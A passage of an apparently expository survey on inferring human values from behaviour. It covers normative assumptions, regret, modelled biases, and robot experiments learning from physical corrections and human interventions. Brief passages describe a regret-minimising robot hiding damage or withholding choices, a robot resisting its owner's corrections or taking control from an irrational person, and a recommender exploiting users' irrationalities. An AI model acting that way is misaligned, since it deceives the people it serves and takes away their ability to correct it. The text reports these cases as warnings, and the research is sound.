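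One commenter on that version thought a few obvious constraints would be enough. The commenter had used a knife that morning to make a sandwich rather than to stab themselves, and argued that a learner could therefore discard any reward function that favours the stabbing. Armstrong replied that a huge number of bad reward functions would remain, and that adding enough examples to rule them all out would amount to writing the right one by hand. They never agreed on how much a designer has to build in, but the commenter accepted that some assumption is necessary.

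Economists have run into the same problem. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, argue that choices alone can't reveal what makes people better off, even if people are fully rational. Someone who always shares when they can may enjoy sharing, or they may share only to avoid feeling guilty and would be happier without the option.

Kőszegi and Rabin also show that a modest assumption can help separate values from mistakes. Suppose a coin has just come up heads three times, and a woman chooses a bet that pays \$85 for heads and \$120 for tails over one that pays \$120 for heads and \$90 for tails. After three tails, she makes the opposite choice. If her liking for money doesn't depend on coin flips, she must believe that a run of one side makes the other more likely, which is the gambler's fallacy. Now suppose that after three heads she prefers four apples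 for heads and four oranges for tails to five oranges for heads and five apples for tails. She expects tails, so she is giving up a piece of fruit for a better chance of getting oranges. The learner can infer that she prefers oranges, but only because it assumed that her liking for money doesn't depend on the coin and used her bets to work out what she expected.

### Trusting what people regret

People judge each other's mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*. Each one favours one pair of planner and reward function over another that predicts exactly the same behaviour.

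Armstrong's candidate assumption is that when people express regret, they reveal something true about their reward function. In his example, a person receives a gift that is equally likely to be a sword or an iPhone, then says either "I'm happy with my gift" or "I'm unhappy with my gift". Suppose they say they are happy after getting the sword and unhappy after getting the iPhone.

In a condensed version of Armstrong's notation, three numbers describe what this person wants:

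- $a$ is how much more they value the sword than the iPhone.
- $u$ is how much they would rather say "happy" than "unhappy" after getting the sword.
- $v$ is the same for the iPhone.

The example treats the words as mere actions, so they don't have to match how the person feels. If the person is rational, they must want to say what they said, so $u \ge 0$ and $v \le 0$. If they are anti-rational, the signs flip, giving $u \le 0$ and $v \ge 0$. Neither case restricts $a$, because the person did nothing to influence which gift they got. Leaving out ties, four kinds of people fit the behaviour:

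| Planner | Gift wanted | What the person wants to say | Still possible if regret is true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Sword | The truth | Yes |
| Rational | iPhone | The opposite of the truth | No |
| Anti-rational | Sword | The opposite of the truth | Yes |
| Anti-rational | iPhone | The truth | No |

The regret assumption makes $a$ positive, which rules out both people who want the iPhone. But it applies only to the gift and doesn't determine the planner, so it still allows an anti-rational person who loves swords, wants to hide it, and fails every time they try to lie about it.

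To rule out this person, Armstrong lets the recipient influence the gift. Suppose they keep hinting that they want a sword. An anti-rational person who wanted the sword would do the opposite, so the hints rule them out. The hints don't rule out someone who is good at getting gifts but very bad at lying. However, that planner needs one rule for hinting and another for speaking, so it is more complex than a planner that is rational throughout. Preferring the simplest explanation now helps, because the regret assumption no longer allows the learner to flip every sign at once. Repeating the experiment with variations strengthens the case.

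The example includes only planners that are rational, anti-rational or a mixture of the two. An indifferent planner, which produces the same hints and remarks whatever the person wants, would still fit the observed behavior. The learner would still be right about the sword, because the regret assumption settles that directly, but it couldn't use the hints to infer anything else.

The person in this example also feels disappointment rather than regret in the usual sense, because they didn't choose the gift. *Normative assumptions*, a follow-up by Armstrong, distinguishes regret about an outcome from regret about an action. "I wish the coffee hadn't spilled" is evidence about the speaker's reward function. "Why didn't I stop to think?" is also evidence about their planner, because the speaker is saying they acted badly by their own standards. A learner most needs this second kind of regret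 to separate values from mistakes.

### When regret misleads

Armstrong has doubts about the proposal because people are polite. Someone who gets an iPhone from a beloved but formal relative will probably say they are happy with it even if they aren't. A learner that takes this at face value would then get their preference backwards.

The designer could tell the learner to discount remarks made out of politeness, but there are many such exceptions, and each one complicates the assumption. The argument against the bad liar relied on the simple assumption that people's expressions of regret are true. Once that assumption has a long list of exceptions, the learner is again trying to separate values from complicated errors.

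In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong imagines three variations on anchoring, in which people change how much they will pay for something. In the first, they have heard a random number. In the second, the seller has complimented or insulted them, and in the third, the seller has done so while the exchange was broadcast to the world. Armstrong calls the change a bias in the first case, perfectly rational in the third, and somewhere between the two in the second. The behaviour is the same each time, so the different judgements come from a view about what people can reasonably care about.

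Asking people whether their regret was genuine might help, but their answers, like their expressions of regret, can be biased or dishonest. Some people may also regret everything they do, so their regret reveals little about what they would have preferred.

A system that only minimises regret would be dangerous, and Armstrong warns that designers may build one if they don't balance the regret assumption with others. A coffee robot could reduce its owner's regret by carrying the cup more carefully, but also by hiding the damage, never mentioning that there was another route, or no longer giving the owner choices to regret.

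Psychologists can test whether people predict their regret well or regret the right things, but no experiment can establish the assumption that regret tracks what people value. An experimenter would need another measure of what people value, and that measure would need an assumption too. Armstrong accepts this and treats normative assumptions as part of the definition of a person's reward function. A designer then has to judge whether that definition is good.

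### Corrections need an assumption too

A correction is still behaviour, even if it looks more objective than regret because the owner physically moves the arm. An anti-rational owner who wanted the cup to go over the laptop would push it away from the laptop. Reward-rational choice excludes this owner by assuming that people tend to choose what they want, and the inequality $R(\xi_h) > R(\xi)$ contains that assumption.

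Learning from a person's push to correct a robot still requires an assumption, but it can be weaker than the one needed to learn from a demonstration, because the push only has to improve on what the robot was doing. People are more likely to satisfy this assumption, though a startled owner may still push the wrong way.

Corrections can also conflict with what the same person did earlier. Suppose the owner tells the robot to take the shortest route, then pushes it away from the laptop. Either the instruction was careless or the owner pushed in a panic. Most people would trust the push, because the owner had seen more by then, but this is a judgement about which action better reflects what the owner wants. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) let people make this judgement for themselves. They asked participants which rules of rational choice they wanted to follow, then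 let them revise any choices between lotteries that broke those rules. Many did, but we can call their original choices mistakes only if we trust the revised ones more.

Designers may make such assumptions without noticing. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) point out in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that programmers can build them in when they "correct obvious errors" or attach value-laden labels to data. An editor who fixes a chatbot's answer is also judging what the answer should have been, though they may think of it as removing a mistake.

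The assumption also affects whether a robot obeys. If a robot concludes that its owner's pushes are often mistakes, it has a reason to resist them. Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person.

### Building in known biases

One response is to accept that learners need assumptions and to base them on what psychology has found about human error. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a learner that allows for false beliefs and temptation. Its example is someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking perfectly and still be wrong about what they value.

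They represent temptation with *hyperbolic discounting*, under which a reward $d$ days away counts for $1/(1+d)$ of its value. \$110 tomorrow therefore feels like \$55, so the person takes \$100 today. But \$110 in 31 days feels slightly better than \$100 in 30 days, so they plan to wait, and then change their mind on day 30.

In the main example from Evans and colleagues, someone walks to lunch in a small grid of streets. They end up at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian cafe once, taking a longer route to the cafe that avoids passing the donut shop. A learner that allows only for random errors concludes that they prefer donuts. Evans and colleagues' model gives a 59% probability that they prefer the cafe, because the detour makes sense for someone avoiding temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% also thought the walker preferred the cafe.

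That is a narrow majority, so the experiment gives only weak support for this inference. It also uses other people's judgements as the standard, so it tests whether the model's normative assumptions match theirs. Modelling hyperbolic discounting as an error assumes that the walker's long-term view is the right one, and a person who cared most about eating donuts might disagree.

When the learner's assumption about a bias is right, though, the bias can be useful. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person who can reach one of two rewards only by risking a fall into a hole. A rational person stays away whichever reward they prefer, so the learner can't infer their preference. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward they like more. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows how little a learner can infer without a detailed assumption about errors.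 If it knows only that someone is getting better at a task, meaning that their average technical regret shrinks towards zero, it can infer their favourite action in each situation but nothing general about how they rank the others. The learner needs those other rankings to estimate how strongly someone disvalues something.

A designer who lists known biases may leave out important ones. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* and suggest *resource rationality* instead, the view that people make good use of limited time and thinking, and that many apparent biases are sensible shortcuts. This makes the anti-rational owner implausible, since working out the best option only to avoid it is a strange use of limited thought. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say this may avoid the problem Armstrong and Mindermann found. It would do so by making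 a different normative assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann thought a version of the idea would be extremely difficult to put into practice.

Learning people's biases can also be dangerous. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a system that recommends one video a day and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. Each video has five features that appeal to the user's preferences and five that exploit their irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. When the system chose the video the user would most enjoy, users finished 46% of its videos, and its choices scored about +3 on average for the user. When it knew both the user's preferences and their irrationalities, users finished about 77%, but the average score fell to about −2.4, meaning they would have been better off doing something else.

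Among the systems designed to maximise viewing, the one that began with only the user's preferences did the least harm, and its recommendations got worse as it learned the user's irrationalities. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is better to teach a system values directly than to have it learn biases and infer values from behaviour. The simulation supports this for systems whose goal differs from the user's. It doesn't show that knowing a user's biases is harmful when a system is designed to help them. Without some knowledge of those biases, a system that learns from behaviour may mistake them for values.

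### Are preferences the right target?

All of these proposals assume that people have a reward function to find. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from their values and reasons, often at the moment of choosing. A preference shows only that a person ranks one option above another, not whether they thought it was kinder, safer or more honest, so it does little to help a system predict what they would endorse in a new situation.

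Sometimes people can't rank their options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. This person may not prefer either option, yet not be indifferent between them. A single reward function can't represent this because it gives every option a number.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. The person evaluates the options by each of their values, weighs those evaluations against each other where they can, and then decides. They also suggest that an AI assistant should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant rather than satisfy someone's preferences. The people it affects would negotiate and agree on those standards.

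*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) treats preferences as the result of memories, identity and social context. It objects that inverse reinforcement learning depends on a reward function that stays the same over time. In economics, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticises the common practice of treating departures from rational choice theory as mistakes.

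If these critics are right, a mistake is better understood as failing to act on one's own reasons, or to meet a standard one accepts, than as departing from a fixed reward function. A learner would still need to decide which reasons and standards are the person's own. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that decisions alone may contain too little information for this, and suggest that language models could supply some of it because they have learned how people use words like "helpful" and "honest". Explanations of failures would then be especially valuable. For example, an owner who says that a spill would have wrecked the laptop gives the robot a reason to keep coffee away from the camera too.

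## What robot experiments show about corrections

A conventional robot arm treats a push as a disturbance. If it is carrying a cup over a laptop and its owner pushes it away, it gives way like a spring, then swings back to its old path when they let go. To protect the laptop, the owner has to keep pushing until the cup is past it. Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues argued in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017) that people usually push a robot because it is doing something wrong, so a push is evidence about what the robot should be doing instead.

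### From a push to new weights

A push moves the arm at one moment, but a reward function scores whole trajectories. The robot therefore has to guess which trajectory the owner had in mind. In the method of Bajcsy and colleagues, it takes its own planned path, shifts it in the direction of the push, and spreads the shift smoothly over the neighbouring points. If $\xi$ is the plan and $\xi_h$ is the shifted path, the robot updates its estimated weights $\hat\theta$ like this:

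$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta + \alpha\big(\phi(\xi_h) - \phi(\xi)\big)$$

A feature's weight rises if the push increased that feature and falls if the push reduced it. The designer sets $\alpha$, which controls how much the weights change. The robot then plans a new path with the new weights and repeats the process at every time step while the owner is pushing.

The rule comes from a version of the choice model in which people like high-scoring trajectories and dislike effort. After some approximations, the most probable weights are the ones that maximise

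$$\theta \cdot \big(\phi(\xi_h) - \phi(\xi)\big) - \frac{1}{2\alpha}\lVert\theta - \hat\theta\rVert^2$$

The left term favours weights that make the corrected path much better than the plan, and the right term penalises weights far from the old estimate. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update rule.

This example of one update uses made-up numbers and $\alpha = 1$. The robot already penalizes long paths and tilted cups, but it gives the laptop no weight. The owner pushes the arm away from the laptop, which makes the path longer and accidentally tips the cup.

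| Feature (0 to 1) | Plan | After the push | Change | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearness to the laptop | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.7 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Path length | 0.4 | 0.6 | +0.2 | −1 | −0.8 |
| Tilt of the cup | 0.1 | 0.4 | +0.3 | −1 | −0.7 |

The robot has correctly learned to avoid the laptop. But it has also learned to put less weight on keeping its path short and the coffee level, which the owner didn't intend. The longer path was an unavoidable side effect of protecting the laptop, and the tilt was an accident, but the rule treats both as things the owner wanted.

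The new laptop weight is also a poor measure of how strongly the owner minds. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the same push would have given a weight of −0.35. Repeated pushes don't solve this, because the owner stops pushing once the path looks right. The weight then stops changing, whether the owner would have accepted a slightly longer detour or a huge one. A harder push does produce a bigger update, because it shifts the path further, but the penalty for effort drops out of the calculation because it is the same whatever the owner values.

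Bajcsy and colleagues tested the rule with ten people and a seven-jointed arm carrying a cup. The robot tilted the cup in one task, carried it too high above the table in another, and took it over a laptop in the third. Participants corrected both a robot that learned from pushes and one that returned to its planned path. With the learning robot, they used less force and spent less time pushing, and the robot came closer to the desired path. They rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 out of 7, against 1.7 for the other robot, though they didn't find it more predictable.

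This was good evidence that a robot can use a person's pushes to correct its behaviour during a task. But the robot had only one weight to learn in each task, so it couldn't attribute a push to the wrong feature.

### Which feature did the owner mean?

One fix is to assume that each push is meant to correct one feature. The robot updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. In the table, that feature is nearness to the laptop, so the other two weights stay at −1. But a clumsy push can change some other feature more, and the robot then updates the wrong weight. If the push had raised the tilt from 0.1 to 0.9, the robot would have learned nothing about the laptop and concluded that the owner barely minds a tilted cup.

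Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, give the full results of a 2018 study of this idea. They first simulated a person who wanted the cup nearer the table but tended to pull it towards their own body by accident. This person had to correct the robot on an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated one at a time. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, the two methods did equally well.

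Twelve people, eleven with technical backgrounds, then corrected a real robot arm. In one task the robot carried the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. Each person did both tasks with both methods, and the experimenters told them how each method worked.

When both weights were wrong, updating one at a time gave a more accurate final reward function. When only the height was wrong, a robot that updated one weight at a time was better at leaving the cup's angle alone, but it learned the height less accurately than a robot that updated everything. In both tasks, updating one weight at a time led to fewer changes in the wrong direction, and participants reported less need to undo what the robot had learned. But they didn't push any less, and the paths the robot followed were about equally good overall.

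The study had twelve participants and three features, so it gives modest support to the idea of learning about one feature from each correction. Losey and colleagues suspect that this approach helps more as tasks get more complicated, but a household robot might have to learn about dozens of features, many of them hard for its owner to picture. The approach would also be wrong whenever the owner meant to change two things at once.

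### Pushes that only make sense together

Sometimes no single push on a robot shows what the person wants. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes two robot arms carrying a full bag of groceries towards the wrong end of a table. The person can push only one arm at a time. Pushing one arm towards the correct end squeezes or stretches the bag, and the person has to move the other arm to restore the bag's shape. A robot that interprets each push separately wrongly infers from the first one that the person doesn't care about the bag.

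Li and colleagues score the whole sequence instead. For each candidate reward function, they add up the scores of the paths after each push, giving less weight to earlier paths, and subtract the person's effort. They then compare this total with the best total possible with the same number of pushes. Even someone who cares a great deal about the groceries has to squeeze the bag briefly, so a brief squeeze is no longer strong evidence that the person doesn't care about them. The robot needs information about what else the person could have done, as it does with the off switch.

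Nine people tried this with real robot arms, five times each. The method identified the right reward function 82% of the time. A method that looked only at the final path was right 53% of the time, and one that treated the pushes as independent was right 31% of the time. Guessing among the three candidates would be right about a third of the time, so the independent method did no better than chance.

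The advantage of learning from the whole sequence of corrections depended on the task. In an online experiment in which 15 people steered simulated robots, the final path was about as informative as the whole sequence when there was one robot to correct. With two robots it was much less informative, because participants couldn't fix everything and the final path still contained faults. An owner who nudges a single arm away from a laptop probably doesn't need the more complicated method. The method also picked from a short list that included the right answer, which a robot in someone's home wouldn't have.

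### When the robot lacks the right feature

All of these methods assume that the robot already has a feature for whatever the owner cares about. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations* (2023) considers a robot with no feature for distance to objects. When its owner pushes the coffee away from the laptop, the robot attributes the push to some other feature and learns the wrong preference.

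An early response was to have the robot notice when it doesn't understand a push. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, reuse $\beta$, the number in the choice model that measures how reliably a person picks the better option. Instead of fixing it in advance, the robot estimates it from the push:

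$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\big(\lVert u_h\rVert^2 - \lVert u_h^*\rVert^2\big)}$$

Here $u_h$ is the person's push, and $u_h^*$ is the gentlest push that would have changed the features the robot knows about by the same amount. $k$ is 7 for an arm with seven joints, and $\lambda$ is the weight on effort.

Suppose the robot knows only about height above the table, and $\lambda = 1$. The owner pushes the arm straight down with a squared effort of 5, when 4 would have been enough. Then $\hat\beta = 7/2 = 3.5$, and the robot can be fairly confident that the push was about height. Now suppose the owner twists the arm to level the cup, which happens to lower it by the same amount. The squared effort is 25, so $\hat\beta$ is about 0.17. The twist took far more effort than lowering the cup required, which suggests that the owner wanted something else.

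The robot then multiplies its usual update by the probability that its known features explain the push. Bobu and colleagues used pushes whose purpose they knew to learn how this probability depends on $\hat\beta$. If the probability is 0.1, a change of 0.3 in a weight shrinks to 0.03. In their example of a person trying to keep a mug upright, a robot using the ordinary rule kept changing the weight it gave to height and moved erratically, while theirs mostly left that weight alone. An earlier version, *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), found that the approach also reduced unintended learning in a study with people and a real robot arm.

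This protects what the robot already knows, but it doesn't learn to keep the mug upright. It ignores corrections about things its designer forgot, which may be the ones it most needs. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working closely with someone could stop and ask what they meant. The estimate can also be wrong in either direction. A clumsy push about height looks wasteful too, so the robot may ignore it, and a robot with many features can often find a plausible but false explanation for a push about something else.

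Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) went further in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* by having the person teach the missing feature. The person gives *feature traces*, guiding the arm from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak, such as from directly above the laptop to well clear of it. A neural network then learns a feature whose value falls along each trace. This took less data than training a neural network to learn the whole reward function from demonstrations, and the results generalized better to new situations. A trace shows the robot the bad situation directly, which a skilled demonstration seldom does. But the person has to know which feature the robot is missing, and has to put the coffee over the laptop to teach it.

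A robot can also learn without a list of features. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey trained neural networks to score the robot's situation directly. They compared this with feature traces and with a learner that assumed its list was complete, using simulated people who gave one demonstration and 19 corrections. The networks did better than both when the robot lacked the feature for the laptop or for the cup's angle, but no better and sometimes worse when it had every relevant feature.

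Missing features also impair learning from comparisons. Mehta and Losey simulated 500 people who each gave one demonstration and answered ten comparisons. A learner that lacked one of the three relevant features got worse as it received more answers, because it kept fitting them to the two features it had.

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Even a robot that can learn new features may be unable to tell which object the owner cares about. Suppose a cup stands beside the laptop, the arm passes 10 centimetres from each, and the owner drags it away until it is 40 centimetres from both. The owner could have been protecting either object, and more pushes in the same scene won't help much, because moving away from one always means moving away from the other.

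*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, by Ngui, McBeth and Amato, has the person move the objects instead of changing the robot's motion. The robot replays exactly the same motion while the person rearranges the scene until that motion is acceptable. If the arm passes 10 centimetres from both a laptop and a cup, and the person slides the laptop 30 centimetres away, the arm is now 40 centimetres from the laptop and still 10 from the cup. The length of the path and the arm's posture haven't changed, so the person's objection must have something to do with the laptop.

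Ngui and colleagues tested this with feature traces made by moving the arm and by moving objects. When the laptop stood alone, all of their models eventually learned from arm movements to avoid it. When a cup stood beside it, every model instead learned to avoid the area where the laptop and cup had been, so it would have avoided the wrong place once the laptop moved. From traces made by moving objects, one model learned a feature close to the right one.

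The designers gave that model the arm's position relative to each object, along with the object's type and properties such as whether it was fragile. Two models that had to infer these relations learned to avoid far too large an area. The method based on earlier feature traces couldn't connect the feature with the laptop at all. Although the edit made the evidence unambiguous, most of the models couldn't use it.

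The authors also made all the traces themselves and ran no user study. They knew which object mattered and which edit would reveal that. A real owner might move the laptop because they want to use it, move both objects to clear a space, or find it easier to grab the robot's arm. And a sofa or a sleeping child isn't easy to move.

Scene edits could still help measure how strongly someone wants to avoid something. For future work, Ngui and colleagues propose asking people to stop as soon as the robot's motion becomes acceptable. An owner who stops with the laptop 15 centimetres from the arm has shown that 14 is too close and 16 is more than they need. Combined with the effort of moving the laptop, this could show how much the owner would give up for its safety. An ordinary push doesn't give this information, because people have no reason to stop exactly at the boundary.

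### Corrections against demonstrations and comparisons

Mehta and Losey also compared the signals on the same tasks. Fifteen simulated people taught an arm to carry coffee close to a table or around a laptop. Each gave six pieces of feedback, either all of one kind or split equally between two or three kinds, and the robot learned from scratch.

Corrections alone led to lower technical regret than demonstrations alone or comparisons alone. Combining two corrections, two demonstrations and two comparisons worked better than using only one or two of these types of signal. This fits the theoretical result that different signals can provide information the others lack. Corrections also did better here than in the simulations by Metz and colleagues, perhaps because each correction fixed only the part of the motion that was wrong.

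Some of the advantage may come from the timing of the feedback rather than from corrections themselves. Mehta and Losey point out that the simulated people gave all their demonstrations before the robot updated its reward function. The corrections came one at a time, so each could address whatever the robot was still getting wrong. A demonstrator who watched the robot's latest attempt before choosing what to show next might have reduced this advantage.

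It is also hard to learn from only six comparisons. Each answer picks one of two options, so six answers can distinguish at most 64 possibilities, which is very few for a neural network that starts with no knowledge of the task. In the theoretical work, comparisons were most informative when there were many of them. The result therefore supports using corrections when feedback is scarce, but it doesn't show that they would still outperform comparisons after a thousand answers.

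Mehta and Losey then ran a study with 15 real people that compared complete learning methods rather than single signals. Each person taught one task to four learners, again giving each learner six pieces of feedback. The learner that received two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons generally had lower regret than the others. That learner also used a different algorithm, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the corrections.

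With two of the other learners, participants could correct part of the robot's motion instead of demonstrating the whole task again. But after two demonstrations, the robot was still so far from what they wanted that they all kept demonstrating, which the simulations couldn't have revealed. Corrections seem useful mainly when the robot is already roughly right, since otherwise there is too much to fix. This is another reason to start with demonstrations.

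Corrections and demonstrations can also share a bias, because both are limited by what a person can physically do. Mehta and Losey imagine someone who can't reach the far side of a table. Every demonstration stops short, so a robot that learns from them will stop short too. If the person corrected the robot by pushing it, the pushes would also stop short. But the person could easily compare two videos and pick the one in which the robot reaches the far side.

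### When the experimenters choose the values

In the studies with real people described above, participants taught the robot a reward function chosen by the experimenters rather than their own values. Bajcsy and colleagues explain that they did this because each person might want something different, and they couldn't observe those preferences directly to check what the robot had learned. They showed participants the path their chosen reward function produced and asked them to get the robot to follow it with as little pushing as possible. Li and colleagues also described the priorities in words.

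This is a sensible way to study the learning algorithm. The pushes come from real people struggling with a heavy, many-jointed arm, and the experimenters can measure the robot's error because they know the right answer. The results on unintended learning and on sequences of pushes depend on having that answer. In effect, the studies test whether people can convey a message to a robot by pushing it.

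Experiments that show people the right path and tell them to produce it can't test whether people's own corrections reflect what they value. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), a study with 60 participants, identifies three assumptions behind learning from corrections: people step in only when the robot's objective differs substantially from their own, they can tell accurately whether a correction is needed, and they trade off precision against physical effort. Giving people the right path makes the first two assumptions much easier to satisfy. At home, an owner might push a robot arm because it startled them, or let it pass over a laptop because they were on the phone.

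These studies provide even less evidence about how strong a disvalue is. Bajcsy and colleagues showed participants a path rather than a set of weights, and many different weights produce the same path. A participant who saw the cup go around the laptop couldn't know whether the experimenters' reward function penalised going near the laptop slightly or enormously, so the robot couldn't learn this from their pushes. Participants also had nothing of their own to lose if the robot got it wrong.

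An experiment on how strongly people hold their values would need participants with something at stake, such as their own belongings or money, and detours of different lengths. The experimenters could use each person's pushes to predict how long a detour they would accept, then compare the prediction with what the person chose later. This would assume that the later choice reflected the person's values better than the pushes did, but it would at least test whether corrections predict what people are willing to give up.

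## What robot experiments show about when people intervene

The owner watches the arm and pushes it away from the laptop when they decide it needs pushing. The learning rules of Bajcsy, Losey and their colleagues use only the push, but its timing and the stretches when the owner left the arm alone are also evidence of what the owner will tolerate.

### When stepping in is worth the trouble

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, ask you to imagine a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a countertop. You would probably step in if the jar were glass, and you'd be less likely to if it were plastic. Your decision depends on what you think the robot is about to do and how bad the result would be. It also depends on how much trouble it is to intervene. In slightly simplified notation, their model is:

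$$P(\text{intervene}) = \Phi\big(Q(s, a_h) - \bar{Q}(s) - c\big)$$

Here $s$ is the current situation and $a_h$ is what the person would do if they took over. $Q(s, a_h)$ is the value of that action, including everything that follows from it. $\bar{Q}(s)$ is the average value of what the person thinks the robot might do, and $c$ is the burden of intervening. The function $\Phi$ turns the result into the probability that the person intervenes, which is above one half when the result is positive and below when it is negative. So people tend to step in when their own action seems better than what they expect of the robot by more than $c$.

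Korkmaz and Bıyık argue that when someone chooses not to intervene, the robot's actions were already good enough. But "good enough" includes a lot of behaviour the person dislikes. Suppose that going well around the laptop is worth 10 points to the owner, skimming past it is worth 8, and going over it is worth 2. Getting up from the sofa to stop the robot subtracts 4 points, while reaching out from beside it subtracts none.

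| Where the owner is | What they expect the robot to do | Gap in value | Cost | Chance of stepping in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the sofa | Skim past the laptop | 2 | 4 | 2% |
| Beside the robot | Skim past the laptop | 2 | 0 | 98% |
| On the sofa | Go over the laptop | 8 | 4 | Over 99% |
| On the sofa | Go well around the laptop | 0 | 4 | Under 1% |

The first two rows describe the same owner, with the same values, watching the same robot. If the owner stays silent on the sofa, a learner can conclude only that their objection is worth less than about 4 points, not that skimming past the laptop is fine. In the last row, the owner stays seated because they trust the robot to go around. If it then goes over the laptop, their silence came from a mistaken expectation, so the learner can't infer from it how much they mind.

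If the cost of intervening were known, timing could help the learner estimate how strong a disvalue is. If an owner steps in when the cost is 1 point but not when it is 4, the disvalue is roughly 1 to 4 points, whereas a push usually gives only a lower bound. However, Korkmaz and Bıyık set the cost $c$ by hand for each task rather than measuring it, and in the simulations they chose it to keep interventions below 30%.

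MILE trains two neural networks together to reproduce when people stepped in and what they did. One network learns how the person would act, and the other learns what the person expects of the robot. Korkmaz and Bıyık tested MILE on a real robot arm that had to fit an octagonal block through a matching hole. The arm had already learned from 120 demonstrations but still couldn't do the task. After four rounds of three supervised attempts, it succeeded 80% of the time.

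Korkmaz and Bıyık also ran a study with ten people, who intervened at a rate of about 30 to 40%. The model predicted their interventions better than an ordinary neural network did, and better than always guessing that nobody would step in. The participants had watched three of the robot's attempts beforehand, so they had a better idea of what to expect. The researchers acknowledge that the model assumes people have an accurate picture of the robot. Its predictions also depend only on the current situation, while a real person may wait to see whether the robot recovers.

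### Learning from the stretches when nobody steps in

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, use silence more simply, without modelling effort or expectations. Their learner gives each action in each situation a cost, where higher means worse, and compares it with a fixed threshold $B$. A supervised drive then provides three kinds of constraint:

| Part of the drive | Constraint |
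|---|---|
| The person leaves the car alone | $\text{cost}(s, a) \le B$ |
| The last stretch before the person takes over | $\text{cost}(s, a) > B$ |
| The person is driving | $\text{cost}(s, a_h) < \text{cost}(s, a')$ for every other action $a'$ |

The designer decides how long the "last stretch" is. For a one-tenth-scale car, Spencer and colleagues used 15 steps, or about three metres.

They compared this method with HG-DAgger, which learns only from what the person does after taking over. On a sharp right turn with a human supervisor, HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions after 223 steps of human driving, against 311 for the method that also learned from the times the person didn't intervene. But HG-DAgger's car kept weaving. Most of its examples were of someone swerving back from a wall, and a learner that copies only such recoveries has no reason to avoid situations that require them.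 Compared with the human's steering, HG-DAgger's was nearly twice as jerky and the other method's was about 18% jerkier.

Spencer and colleagues also prove that a record of emergency stops can be enough to learn a controller that avoids them nearly as well as possible. But the threshold for intervening only separates tolerable behaviour from intolerable behaviour, and the person may still strongly prefer some behaviours to others within each group.

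The approach also needs a consistent supervisor. In one simulated driving game, the supervisor often gave very different scores to situations that looked alike, so the learner received wrong labels for both good and bad situations. It improved quickly at first and then stopped improving. Spencer and colleagues think a novice human might have a similar effect. A supervisor who intervenes constantly prevents the car from making instructive mistakes, and one who hardly ever intervenes gives it too little to learn from.

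### Extending one intervention into the future

If the owner catches the cup a metre from the laptop, the robot has no example of what to do when the cup is ten centimetres away. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, try to fill this gap by predicting where the robot would have gone next.

Suppose a simulated car is drifting towards a barrier and the supervisor steers left. The learner predicts the next few positions the car would have reached if it had carried on. At each one, it assumes the supervisor would still have preferred steering left to carrying on. One intervention then gives several comparisons, including some at dangerous positions the car never had to enter.

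The assumption becomes less reliable the further ahead the learner looks, because steering left may be wrong once the car has moved. But looking only one or two steps ahead misses some of the danger. Four steps worked best in the driving simulator. At ten steps per second, this extended each intervention by less than half a second.

After 10,000 steps of training with a human supervisor, the car completed 76% of its test drives, compared with 46% for the best competing method. In a separate test with a simulated supervisor, removing the predicted comparisons cut the success rate from 81% to 42%. So the comparisons account for much of the improvement.

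Cai and colleagues also tested the method of Spencer and colleagues, which completed only 1% of drives. This shows that success on a simple corner may not carry over to a harder task, but because the test used heavy simulated traffic and a fixed budget of 10,000 steps, it doesn't show that silence is useless as evidence.

The supervisor could also see the car's predicted path on the screen. This partly solves the problem in the last row of the sofa table, since people no longer have to guess what the robot will do. A coffee robot could similarly project its planned route onto the tabletop. But Cai and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation and assume that the supervisor always knows the best correction and carries it out accurately.

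### People wait until the robot gets stuck

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) checked assumptions like these against what people did. Eight people familiar with controlling robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks. This produced 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. For each task, the researchers also trained a reference agent that could estimate how good any situation or action was.

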